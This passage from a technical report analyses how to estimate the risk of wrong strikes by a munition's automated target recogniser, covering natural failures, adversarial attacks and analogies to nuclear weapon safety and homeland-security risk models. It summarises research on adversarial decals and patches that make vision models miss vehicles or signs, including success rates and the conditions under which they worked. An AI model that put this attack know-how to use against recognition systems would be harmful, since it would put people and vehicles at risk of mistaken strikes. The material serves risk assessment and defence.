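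Later evidence from Ukraine fits the finding about crude methods. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russian electronic warfare as far more effective at jamming with broadband noise than at systematic spoofing, even though the control signals of many small Ukrainian drones could in theory be spoofed. This evidence is about radio links, but it suggests that an army under pressure will often choose the simpler method.

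A judgement from 2022 that attacks required too much knowledge is weak evidence about an enemy in 2026. Zhang and colleagues themselves described a newer attack on speaker recognition that needed only the ability to query the model. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests with sound played through the air, though mostly in quiet laboratories. AI may also have reduced the expertise attackers need. In risk models published in 2025, cyber attackers with the best AI systems of the time caused more expected harm than those without AI in seven of nine scenarios.

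Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from radar and radio in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that was quickest to notice its equipment had stopped working and replace it. Reacting quickly could reduce the need to forecast a. If the enemy suddenly began to attack half of all uses, with q = 0.30, about 15% of uses would end in a wrong engagement, and the chance of at least one in the first ten uses would be about 80%. A force that inspected what each munition had struck, and could withdraw the recogniser quickly, would limit the harm from a bad forecast, but only after some wrong strikes.

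### Estimates from human experts

The seven-of-nine result comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their models are among the most detailed recent attempts to quantify deliberate attacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The first two factors determine how often attacks happen, and the third resembles q.

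For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, the researchers recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve progressively harder test problems. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, the full model required about 50 estimates from each expert, though the researchers skipped factors that were already close to certain. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second set of answers. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing those of others.

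The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the test problems became harder. Part of the difference may arise because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, can't exceed 1. Even so, the disagreement makes *a* hard to estimate, because *a* depends on quantities of this kind.

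For the munition, suppose analysts expect ten enemy teams to make five attacks each during 1,000 uses. Then a is 50 in 1,000, or 0.05. If the number of teams and the number of attacks per team could each be three times too high or too low, a could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.45, and R from about 0.003 to 0.14. The extremes require both errors to go in the same direction, but if just one of the numbers is three times too high, the correct a is below 0.02, which is under the break-even value rather than above it.

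Experts whose estimates were far from the group average did not reliably give wider ranges, though Murray and colleagues reasoned that they should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.80 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value for attackers without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

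The comparison with the group average cannot show who was right, and Murray and colleagues note that all the experts might be far from the true value. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains that there is too little data on harm from AI-assisted attacks to check such models properly, except for biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit.

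The same reasoning could help estimate the munition's attack probability, a. By the rule of three, 100 uses without an attack would give an upper limit of 3% for a, which is about the break-even value. This limit holds only if the uses are independent and the enemy keeps behaving as before. An enemy who recently captured a munition, for example, may be about to start attacking.

The methodology paper also argues well for writing numbers down despite all this. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage stays the same, its makers have a clear reason to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. A recorded forecast that 5% of uses will come under attack would be useful to an intelligence service even if it turned out to be wrong, as long as somebody later counted the attacks.

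### Estimates from language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, so analysts who looked only at the spread of estimates would have trusted the simulated panel more, even though the two panels differed widely on how much attackers would do.

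In the study that applied confidence rules to an AI safety argument, Barrett and colleagues tested a simulated panel against real outcomes. The panel consisted of 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each with a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, saw a summary of the panel's answers, and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The rounds ended early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points.

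The test used 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities matched the frequency of the outcomes more closely. This is better evidence than agreement between estimators, because the forecasts could be checked against what happened. However, good calibration on general questions does not guarantee good calibration on an enemy's choice of weapons. The panel differed most from the human forecasters on questions that often involved shifting alliances and strategic decisions, and an enemy's decision to attack a recogniser is also strategic.

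The panel also gave fewer extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. This caution does little harm on many questions, but it could change the decision when an attack is rare. If the true value of a were 0.01 and a cautious panel estimated it at 0.05, the official would reject a recogniser that met the limit.

The panel's forecasts tended to be wrong more often when its answers varied widely, though the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Disagreement may be a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring than the number of panellists suggests, because the copies share the same training and the rounds of feedback push them towards the same answer. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 50 of them reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent estimators would. Human analysts who read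 the same intelligence reports have a milder form of this problem.

### Ratings in place of probabilities

Analysts who distrust exact numbers can use broad categories instead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that sorts AI risks into likelihood bands with defined odds and combines these bands with severity levels. Each band spans orders of magnitude, so an analyst can choose one without claiming more precision than the evidence supports.

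Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, and the official's limit for R is 0.01:

| Band for a | Resulting range of R | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0013 to 0.0040 | Accept |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.0040 to 0.031 | Undecided |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.031 to 0.30 | Reject |

A band is enough for a decision unless it contains the break-even value. The middle band for this recogniser contains it, so the official would need narrower bands or a better recogniser.

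A feasibility rating, like Ladkin's rating of possibility, does not measure whether an enemy will want to attack. Wisakanto and colleagues account for intent by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. A feasibility study mainly helps estimate the first and third.

An organisation could also list accidents and attacks in the same table of likelihoods to help it decide which problems to discuss first. The table would need a column for the evidence, since the rating for a natural failure might be based on 3,000 random tests, while an attack might be rated unlikely because four people at a meeting thought it was.

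This difference in evidence becomes clearer when engineers put accidents and attacks in one fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the munition, one branch would contain natural failures. The other would contain an attack, in which the enemy must decide to attack, put a deceptive pattern in place, and fool the recogniser. To calculate the probability of a wrong engagement, engineers need a number for every cause. Random tests provide the numbers for natural failures, and a worst-case claim can provide a limit on the probability that the pattern fools the recogniser. Engineers usually have no data on how likely the enemy is to decide to attack or to get the pattern in place.

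If analysts fill these gaps with ratings such as "low" or "medium", they can no longer calculate a probability for the top of the tree by multiplying and adding. They can still report a probability for natural failures and a separate rating for attacks. To produce the combined risk figure R, they would have to convert the ratings into numbers.

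## Controlled experiments: measuring failure under attack

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a deceptive pattern fools the recogniser, but they cannot reproduce the other parts of an attack there. They show a model the same scenes with and without the pattern and count the failures in each case. To multiply the result, q, by a, an analyst also needs some assurance that q would be about the same in battle, where the enemy chooses the pattern, the place and the moment.

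### One decal, several failure rates

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals to hide vehicles from an overhead camera. They tested the decals on 2,534 views of three vehicles in a simulated city, from heights of about 20 to 60 metres. The attacker knew two of the models completely, but had to use the same flat decal, two metres square, for every vehicle and view, and only colours that a particular printer had reproduced in a test.

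One of the two known models, SegFormer-B0, marks which pixels of an image belong to a vehicle. Without a decal, it found the vehicle in 1,800 views and missed it in the other 734, a natural failure rate of 29%. Adding the decal made it miss the vehicle in about 229 of those 1,800 views, or 12.7%.

The 12.7% is an attack success rate, not the q in the formula for R. Shrestha and colleagues, like many researchers, counted only attacks on inputs that the model had got right beforehand, whereas q covers every attacked use. If all 734 vehicles that the model had already missed stayed hidden under attack, q was 963 out of 2,534, or 38%. It may have been lower, because decals made box trucks easier for this model to find. Even so, using 0.127 as q could understate it by a factor of three.

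The experiment counts missed vehicles instead of wrong engagements, so the results can show how much q varies but can't supply a value for the munition. The same decal gave very different results on different models:

| Model | Did the attacker know it? | Success of an ordinary decal of the same size | Success of the attack decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | No | 17.3% | 76.8% |
| FCN-R50 | No | 1.2% | 19.3% |
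| SegFormer-B0 | Yes | 0.1% | 12.7% |
| RetinaNet | Yes | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | No | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The attacker had no access to the model whose performance fell most. On RetinaNet, most of the effect came from simply having an object on the roof, so a test without an ordinary decal for comparison would have overstated the attacker's skill.

With p = 0.001 and a = 0.05, R is about 0.0018 if q is 1.7% and about 0.039 if q is 76.8%. The attack probability at which R reaches a limit of 0.01 falls from 56% to 1.2%. An official who buys one recogniser can have it tested, so this range matters less to the official than to an analyst who borrows q from published work on another model. The range also matters after a software update, which may replace the network that the testers measured.

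The results also varied on a single model. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated the design process from different random starting points, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 ranged from 12.7% to 17.2%. Three sets of colours that matched in number, brightness and intensity, and differed only in hue, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

Success rose most when the attacker could fit the decal to the scene. On 24 views from almost directly overhead, the general-purpose decal succeeded 42% of the time, while decals designed separately for each view, within the same colour limits, succeeded in all 24. The researchers call this second result an upper bound because they fitted each decal to one fixed image and left out the effects of printing. But an enemy who wants a particular shed struck knows the target won't move and may be able to guess the direction of approach. This task falls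 between the two tests, so q could be anywhere from 42% to 100% for this model and these views.

The 2,534 views are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Shrestha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the three vehicles instead of the views, and the intervals are wide because there are only three vehicles.

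### From simulation to printed patterns

Shrestha and colleagues also printed decals, put them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from a distance scaled down to match. None of the printed decals succeeded, but the upper limit on the success rate was 13.3% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to about 21 failed attempts. The attack's success rate in simulation was 12.1%, which is below that limit, so the test could not show that printing weakened the attack.

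Simulation can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns on a vehicle's roof and on the ground around it, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector. In simulation, the patterns around the vehicle worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%. When printed, the roof pattern worked better because the camera saw it more consistently. A red team that worked only in simulation would have recommended defending against the less dangerous attack. These figures measure the detector's confidence, so an analyst would still need to find out how often the vehicle went undetected.

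Distance matters as well, as RAND's test with a Jeep had already suggested. In an outdoor experiment in *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending self-driving cars, a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign that carried a printed patch:

| Distance to the sign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 to 12 metres | Ineffective |
| 12 to 8 metres | 78% |
| 8 to 4 metres | 100% |
| 4 to 1 metres | 46% |

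Averaged over the whole approach at constant speed, the rate is about 45%. A vehicle that decided at 15 metres would be safe from this patch, but one that decided at 6 metres would miss the sign every time. *AdROD* also cites earlier work suggesting that a car breaks a traffic rule only after the detector has failed over several frames. Testers would need to measure q when the munition commits to a strike, using the same number of frames as the real software.

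### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that works against one attack may fail against an attacker who knows about it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models. The table gives failure rates for three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attackers had access to the model and could change every pixel slightly. The column for random changes, which altered each pixel by up to 3% of its range, covers only images the model had classified correctly.

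| Training method | Ordinary images | Random changes | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.2% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| On the most harmful of several random changes | 10.1% | 1.3% | 58.2% | 100% |
| On attacked images (adversarial training) | 16.2% | 0.4% | 49.1% | 53.7% |

The second method seemed useful against the weaker attack, but it failed more often against stronger ones. Doubling the attacker's search steps raised the failure rate from 58.2% to 66.6%, and two other types of attack raised it to 100%. Adversarial training was much more robust, with a highest failure rate of 53.7% under the attacks tested, though other attacks might raise it further.

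The attack used to measure q can change which model a buyer should choose. With the weaker attack's results, the second model has a lower R than the standard one whenever the attack probability a is above about 11%. With the strongest attack's results, both models have q = 1, and the standard model has the lower R whenever a is below 100% because it fails less often on ordinary images. The adversarially trained model has a lower R than the standard one only when a is above about 19%, because it makes three times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

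This has happened to many defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews a decade of such research, describes a recurring cycle in which researchers announce a robust model that then fails under stronger attacks or looser limits on the attacker. Published tests of military-style recognition can have the same weakness. *ARMOR* (2026) studies networks that recognise targets in radar images and defines robustness as accuracy against one type of attack, with a fixed limit on how much the attack can change the image. The weaker attack in the table is of the same type.

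### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With s = 2%, this is about 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100.

Independence fails when attempts share a cause, as with a pattern that either always works or never does. Differences between targets have a similar effect:

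| Situation, with an average success rate of 2% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half of all recognisers are immune, the others fail 4% of the time | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| The same scene, which either always works or never does | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The formula can also give too low a figure. An attacker who sees which patterns nearly worked will improve the next one, so s rises from attempt to attempt. The decals fitted to single views, each adjusted over 300 rounds, show how far such a search can go.

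The combined figure depends on whether the enemy makes its attempts in battle or beforehand. If the enemy paints 100 sheds and each has a 2% chance of attracting a strike, the expected number of wrong engagements is two, and R already includes them. Replacing q = 0.02 with 0.87 would then count the same attempts twice. But an enemy with a captured munition could try 100 patterns in a workshop, leaving the defender no record of the trials, and paint only the one that worked. The enemy would have an 87% chance of finding such a pattern, and if it works as reliably outdoors, q for the first attack in battle is also about 0.87.

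*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report the attack success rate together with the number of queries the attacker had and the permitted size of the change to the input. It also recommends reporting performance in bad weather and poor light separately from performance under attack.

### Guarantees from formal certificates

A formal certificate removes the uncertainty about repeated attempts, as long as the attacker's changes stay smaller than the certificate's limit, ε. Every such change has s = 0, so repeating the attack does not increase its chance of success.

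The roof decals show that a real attack can go far outside that limit. Most certificates cover small additions to every pixel, for example up to 3% of its range. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal for images in which each pixel covers about 5.6 centimetres of ground. At that resolution the decal fills roughly 1,300 pixels, and it can change any of them from black to white.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, point out that ordinary use can exceed such limits too. A camera on a bumpy road produces rotated or blurred pictures that differ greatly from the originals pixel by pixel, though a person would hardly notice the difference. *PRoA* adds that exact methods of proof scale poorly to large networks and need access to the network's internal structure, which a supplier may not want to share.

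### Probabilistic robustness

*PRoA* therefore measures a less strict property, probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that the model still gives the right answer after a random change to a given input within a stated range. If one in 10,000 nearby images causes an error and all are equally likely, the probabilistic robustness is 0.9999. A certificate for the same range would be impossible because at least one image in it causes an error.

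Testers can estimate this probability by sampling, without seeing inside the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from n samples is within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true value with confidence 1 − δ. An error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples. The inequality assumes that testers fix n in advance, so *PRoA* uses a modified version that lets them keep sampling until the answer is clear.

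The paper argues that some risk always remains after safety measures, and that users can tolerate it if it is small enough. It compares a neural network to a wireless link, which is useful even though noise occasionally destroys a message. The comparison works well for natural failures, but a jammer on the same link can destroy every message, and the measure leaves out this kind of deliberate attack.

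This gap can be large. The standard model in *PRBench* withstood 97.6% of the small random changes but failed every time under attack.

### Adding an operational profile

Dong and colleagues, who included two researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, combined probabilistic robustness with an operational profile to estimate how often a classifier fails in use. Their method has four steps:

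1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell has to be smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, so that a single label is right for the whole cell.
2. Estimate from operational data how often an input will fall in each cell. Call this share Opᵢ for cell i.
3. Test random inputs from each cell and record the fraction that the model gets wrong, λᵢ.
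4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

The sum λ is the probability that a random input is misclassified, which corresponds to p if every misclassification counts as a failure. Dong and colleagues also calculate how uncertainty in the two estimates affects the total.

They demonstrated the method on points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the points lay.

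The same model had an error rate of 1.8% in ordinary testing. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the model's robustness, but the way they labelled the cells may also have contributed. Where a cell contained no data, they used the model's majority answer as the correct label. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there. They acknowledge that this step relies on a strong assumption and suggest that people could label the doubtful cells.

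Images have too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers that describe its main features, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. They applied this method to handwritten digits, small photographs, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability in the first three cases. For the robot, which had to recognise traffic signs, it lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

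Formal proofs could in principle replace the sampling in step 3. Where a proof covers only part of a cell, a cautious analyst would count the rest as failures. This would be extremely pessimistic for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a proof that reached nine-tenths of the way to the edge of the cell in every direction would cover only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cell's volume, which is practically zero.

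### Why this does not measure an attacker

The sum counts each harmful input in proportion to how often it arises by chance. Suppose a certain kind of tractor scene makes up 0.2% of the munition's uses, and the recogniser classifies one in a million images in that cell as a tank. The cell adds 0.002 × 0.000001, or two in a billion, to λ. But an enemy who finds one of those images and can reproduce it on the ground will cause this error every time.

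The same equation would give q if the weights described the attacker's choices instead of ordinary use. Analysts would need to know which cells the attacker will choose and which inputs within them. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, which doesn't hold under attack because an attacker concentrates on the few that cause failures.

Dong and colleagues argue on practical grounds that perfect robustness is rarely achievable and that every application has some acceptable level of risk, so operators need to know how common harmful inputs are. Their method tests many variations of each original image, so it provides more information than a plain accuracy score. They doubt that any existing method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Zhao, one of the same researchers, distinguishes between safety and security, which supports using λ as an estimate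 of p and obtaining q in some other way.

Like p in the winter campaign, λ changes with the profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example from another field. The language model GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another, so its reliability depends heavily on a user's mix of questions.

A robustness test can also support a claim about p less directly. Salako and Muhammad list robustness analyses among the evidence assessors can use to justify their initial confidence in a classifier, before they count failures in operation.

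### Training for rare failures

*PRBench*, a later study, found that adversarial training usually improves resistance to both random changes and attacks. On CIFAR-10, every adversarially trained network of the type in the table survived more than 99% of small random changes. Methods that trained only on random changes gave almost no protection against strong attacks. *PRBench* cautiously suggests that developers may have little practical need for separate training against random changes.

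Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) developed such a method anyway in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. It trains the model on attacked images but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, the model withstood 80.6% of large random changes, compared with 77.0% after ordinary adversarial training, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 82.0% to 82.4%. But the failure rate under attack rose from 54.2% to 67.5%. An official who compared the two models only on unaltered images and random changes would choose the new one. If all uses other than attacks involve unaltered images, the new model has the lower R only when attacks make up less than about 3% of uses.

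## Case histories: nuclear weapons and homeland security

Even with better measurements of failure under attack, the official would still have to decide whether to combine q with p. US agencies faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A weapon spends almost all its life in storage and routine handling, where engineers know the conditions well. Very rarely, a weapon is involved in a plane crash or a fire, where the danger is greater and the conditions are hard to predict.

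### From removable cores to numerical limits

Until the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives until shortly before use, which made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely. Newer designs sealed the two together and relied on switches to prevent a detonation. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how these switches nearly failed in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. An engineer at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, later wrote that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe". On several other flights, shorted wires or human error had enabled the same kind of switch.

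Military analysts had already tried to work out what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. In one study, they assumed that the public would tolerate such explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed limits of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. In another, they estimated a probability of one in 10 million over the lifetime of a single weapon in storage, but a one in five chance of a hydrogen bomb going off within a decade if crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft. Nobody could compare these figures without knowing how many weapons each one covered and for how long.

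Weaver reports that by the late 1960s, agencies also disagreed about what to calculate. Some assumed that an accident had happened and gave the probability that it would cause a nuclear explosion (q in the munition case). Others included the probability of the accident itself (aq). As a result, it was unclear whether individual designs met their requirements.

Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in a letter of 14 March 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces them. The limit is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments, and one in a million (10⁻⁶) per accident or exposure in abnormal environments, such as a crash or a fire. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that begins the arming process.

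The second limit takes the accident as given, so it leaves out how often accidents happen. To find the total risk that the two limits allow, an analyst would need the expected number of accidents in a weapon's lifetime, c:

total risk per weapon ≤ 10⁻⁹ + c × 10⁻⁶.

The two parts are equal when c is one in 1,000:

| Expected accidents per weapon lifetime (c) | Normal part, in billionths | Accident part, in billionths | Total, in billionths |
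|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

For the munition, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.30, the two parts of R were equal when about one use in 300 was attacked. Walske may not have had a value of c in mind, and the balance at one in 1,000 could simply result from his choice of round numbers.

A change in flying policy two months earlier shows how the two calculations differ. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the United States ended its round-the-clock flights with armed bombers the next day. That reduced c for many weapons without altering any of them. A figure that included the probability of an accident would have fallen immediately, and correctly, because the danger to the public had fallen. But the figure would also have improved for a badly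 designed weapon. Walske's accident limit tests only the design, which the laboratories controlled.

The munition's makers are in a similar position. They can improve p and q but have little control over a, how often the enemy attacks, which is a good reason for their contract to set separate limits on p and q. The official deciding whether to send the munition to a particular war is more like the people who scheduled the bomber flights, and needs some estimate of a.

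### Why the engineers turned to design principles

Sandia's engineers soon concluded that they could not show that a weapon met the limits by counting accidents. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports 32 US accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of about 9% on the chance of an explosion per accident, roughly 90,000 times the permitted limit. The bound would be even higher if it excluded the several accidents in which the nuclear material was not in the weapon.

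Deliberate tests could not supply the missing evidence either. Showing a probability below one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. Wolfgang notes that this many tests would use up far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons. The trials would also have to represent all possible accidents, and accidents can combine conditions in ways designers do not expect. In 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing the weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat.

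The engineers therefore studied how parts behave when they burn, melt or break. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and visiting officials that the existing protection was unpredictable. Boards could melt and make new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers then developed a design approach with three main principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep electrical and other energy away from the parts that cause a detonation.
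- **Incompatibility:** the switch through the barrier opens only for a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong signal locks it permanently.
- **Inoperability:** a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails before the barriers do, for example by melting at a lower temperature.

A fire may eventually destroy the barriers, but by then the weapon can no longer detonate. Donnell calls the goal "assured safety", meaning that the weapon stays safe in any accident, including those its designers never considered. Such a goal resembles a worst-case claim more than a natural failure rate, because it covers every accident instead of averaging over them.

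The engineers connected these principles with Walske's numbers by using several safety subsystems that fail independently. If two such subsystems each fail in one accident out of 1,000, both fail in one out of a million. Testing each to the one-in-1,000 level takes about 3,000 trials, the same number as for the munition's p. But a small dependence can invalidate the calculation. If one in every 100 failures of the first subsystem has a cause that also disables the second, both fail in about 11 accidents per million, which is 11 times the limit. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

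He thinks a proper design of this kind meets Walske's limits in any type of accident. Like Donnell and Wolfgang, he worked at Sandia, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon. His claim depends on physical reasoning that nobody has checked against a million accidents, so the chance that the reasoning is wrong could easily be larger than one in a million. The principles are more convincing than the number because engineers can test directly whether one material melts before another.

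Setting the limits did not make existing weapons safe. Each added safety device was another part that could fail when the military wanted the weapon to work, and the army had resisted extra switches for this reason in the 1950s. Refitting old weapons was also expensive. By 1990, more than 20 years after Walske's letter, only half of the US stockpile had the new protection. Weaver wrote in 2014 that the Pentagon and the laboratories were still following essentially the same limits.

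### Accidents do not choose their moment

Walske's letter is a precedent for separate limits, but both of his limits concern unintended events. When a fire starts and how hot it burns do not depend on the strength of the barrier, so the probability of a detonation given an accident can stay roughly constant for as long as the design does. The munition's q, however, can rise as soon as the enemy finds a new pattern.

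Stray electricity is extremely unlikely to reproduce the special arming signal, and one wrong attempt locks the switch. But a saboteur who had stolen the signal would get it right the first time. A one-in-a-million limit for accidents would give no information about this saboteur, just as 3,000 random tests of the recogniser give no information about a painted shed.

US requirements set numerical limits for accidents. By contrast, Donnell describes the general requirements for security and for preventing deliberate unauthorised use as qualitative, although more specific rules on controlling use may include numbers. The nuclear precedent therefore supports separating ordinary conditions from dangerous ones, but offers less support for putting a number on q.

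Security costs at the sites that store nuclear weapons and material climbed steeply after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress later asked for advice on whether probabilistic risk assessment could help. This method breaks a possible disaster, such as an attack, into steps and combines the probabilities of the steps. The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* in 2011. The report advised against using the method to design security for the sites "at this time".

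The committee's main reason was that no one had comprehensively analyzed the strategies an attacker might use or their chances of success. This objection applies to q as well as a. Setting a separate limit for q removes the need to forecast how often attacks will happen, but testers still have to decide which attacks to include.

The committee nevertheless kept some tools that belong to probabilistic risk assessment, because they help people think systematically about weaknesses and how defences depend on one another. It also recommended that sites:

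- list what an attacker might want to achieve
- consider a wide range of capabilities and tactics
- keep track of the information available to an attacker
- use creative methods to think up new forms of attack.

A red team for the recogniser could do all of this without estimating *a*. The National Research Council left its detailed findings out of the public version because they were too sensitive, so outsiders can read its advice but not all the evidence behind it.

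### Floods and terrorists in one department

The US Department of Homeland Security must prepare for both natural disasters and terrorism, so it has a strong interest in measuring the risks of both on one scale. Congress asked for a review of the department's risk analysis in its spending law for the 2008 fiscal year, and the National Academies published the results in 2010. The review covered six of the department's models and processes.

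*Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art. These models often multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a certain flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levees fail at that flow, and the consequence is the damage that follows. Engineers have used this kind of calculation for more than a century and can check its predictions against real floods. Even mature assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but analysts can usually identify the source and size of the uncertainty.

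The National Academies reviewers accepted the same three factors as a way of organising information about terrorism, but rejected multiplying them to calculate the risk, for reasons close to Cox's. They conceded that analysts could in principle estimate probabilities that allow for the links between the factors and then multiply those. The harder problem was feedback, because a choice that affects one factor also changes the others. Their objections therefore cast doubt on whether anyone can estimate the inputs to R = (1 − a)p + aq, but not on the logic of the formula.

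The reviewers also concluded that terrorist and natural risks could not be combined in "one meaningful indicator of risk", and advised the department not to attempt this across all its activities at the time. They gave three main reasons: the threat of terrorism is very uncertain, its social consequences are hard to analyse, and analysts assess the two kinds of risk with different methods.

The uncertainty about the threat and the difference in methods apply to the munition too. The problem of social consequences applies less directly, because p and q both measure wrong engagements, whereas the department has to compare deaths, economic losses and public fear. But people can react very differently even to identical harms. The National Academies point out that many Americans remember where they were when the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, but few recall the Chicago heatwave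 that killed about 600 people over five days that year. An official might likewise find that the public reacts differently to a wrong strike that an enemy provoked, although the reviewers regarded the public's perception as distorted.

### What happened to the formulas in practice

Some of the department's scores were far more precise than their inputs could support. In one demonstration with invented data for a part of Chicago, better security raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78. The presenters called this a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The National Academies could not tell whether this meant 31% fewer casualties, 31% lower losses or something else. They added that if the two scores were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, so security might have worsened.

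In another presentation, a high metal fence with barbed wire scored 71 and a six-foot wooden fence scored 13. Nobody from the department could say whether the ratio of the two scores meant anything.

The combined figure R at least has a clear meaning, as the share of uses that end in a wrong engagement. But it can look more accurate than it is. In an earlier comparison, the rival recogniser had an R of 0.0163 and the original 0.0160. If the original's q were 0.31 instead of 0.30, the order would reverse.

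Practical pressures can also change what a formula measures. In 2008, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, awarded more than $7 billion in security grants, over half of it through programmes that used some form of risk analysis. The agency lacked the staff and time to assess each applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for everyone. In most programmes it weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80%. In some it cut the weight of threat to 10%, partly to make the results depend less on assumptions about terrorists. Since population dominated the estimate of consequences, the National Academies concluded that the formula roughly measured population.

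The agency's caution about threat estimates was reasonable, but it left the formula with little information about terrorism. Something similar could happen to R if officials distrusted estimates of a and set it very low. At a = 0.001, R for the munition is 0.0013, and more than three-quarters of that comes from ordinary failures. R would then supposedly cover attacks but would hardly change with the recogniser's resistance to them.

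### The bioterrorism model

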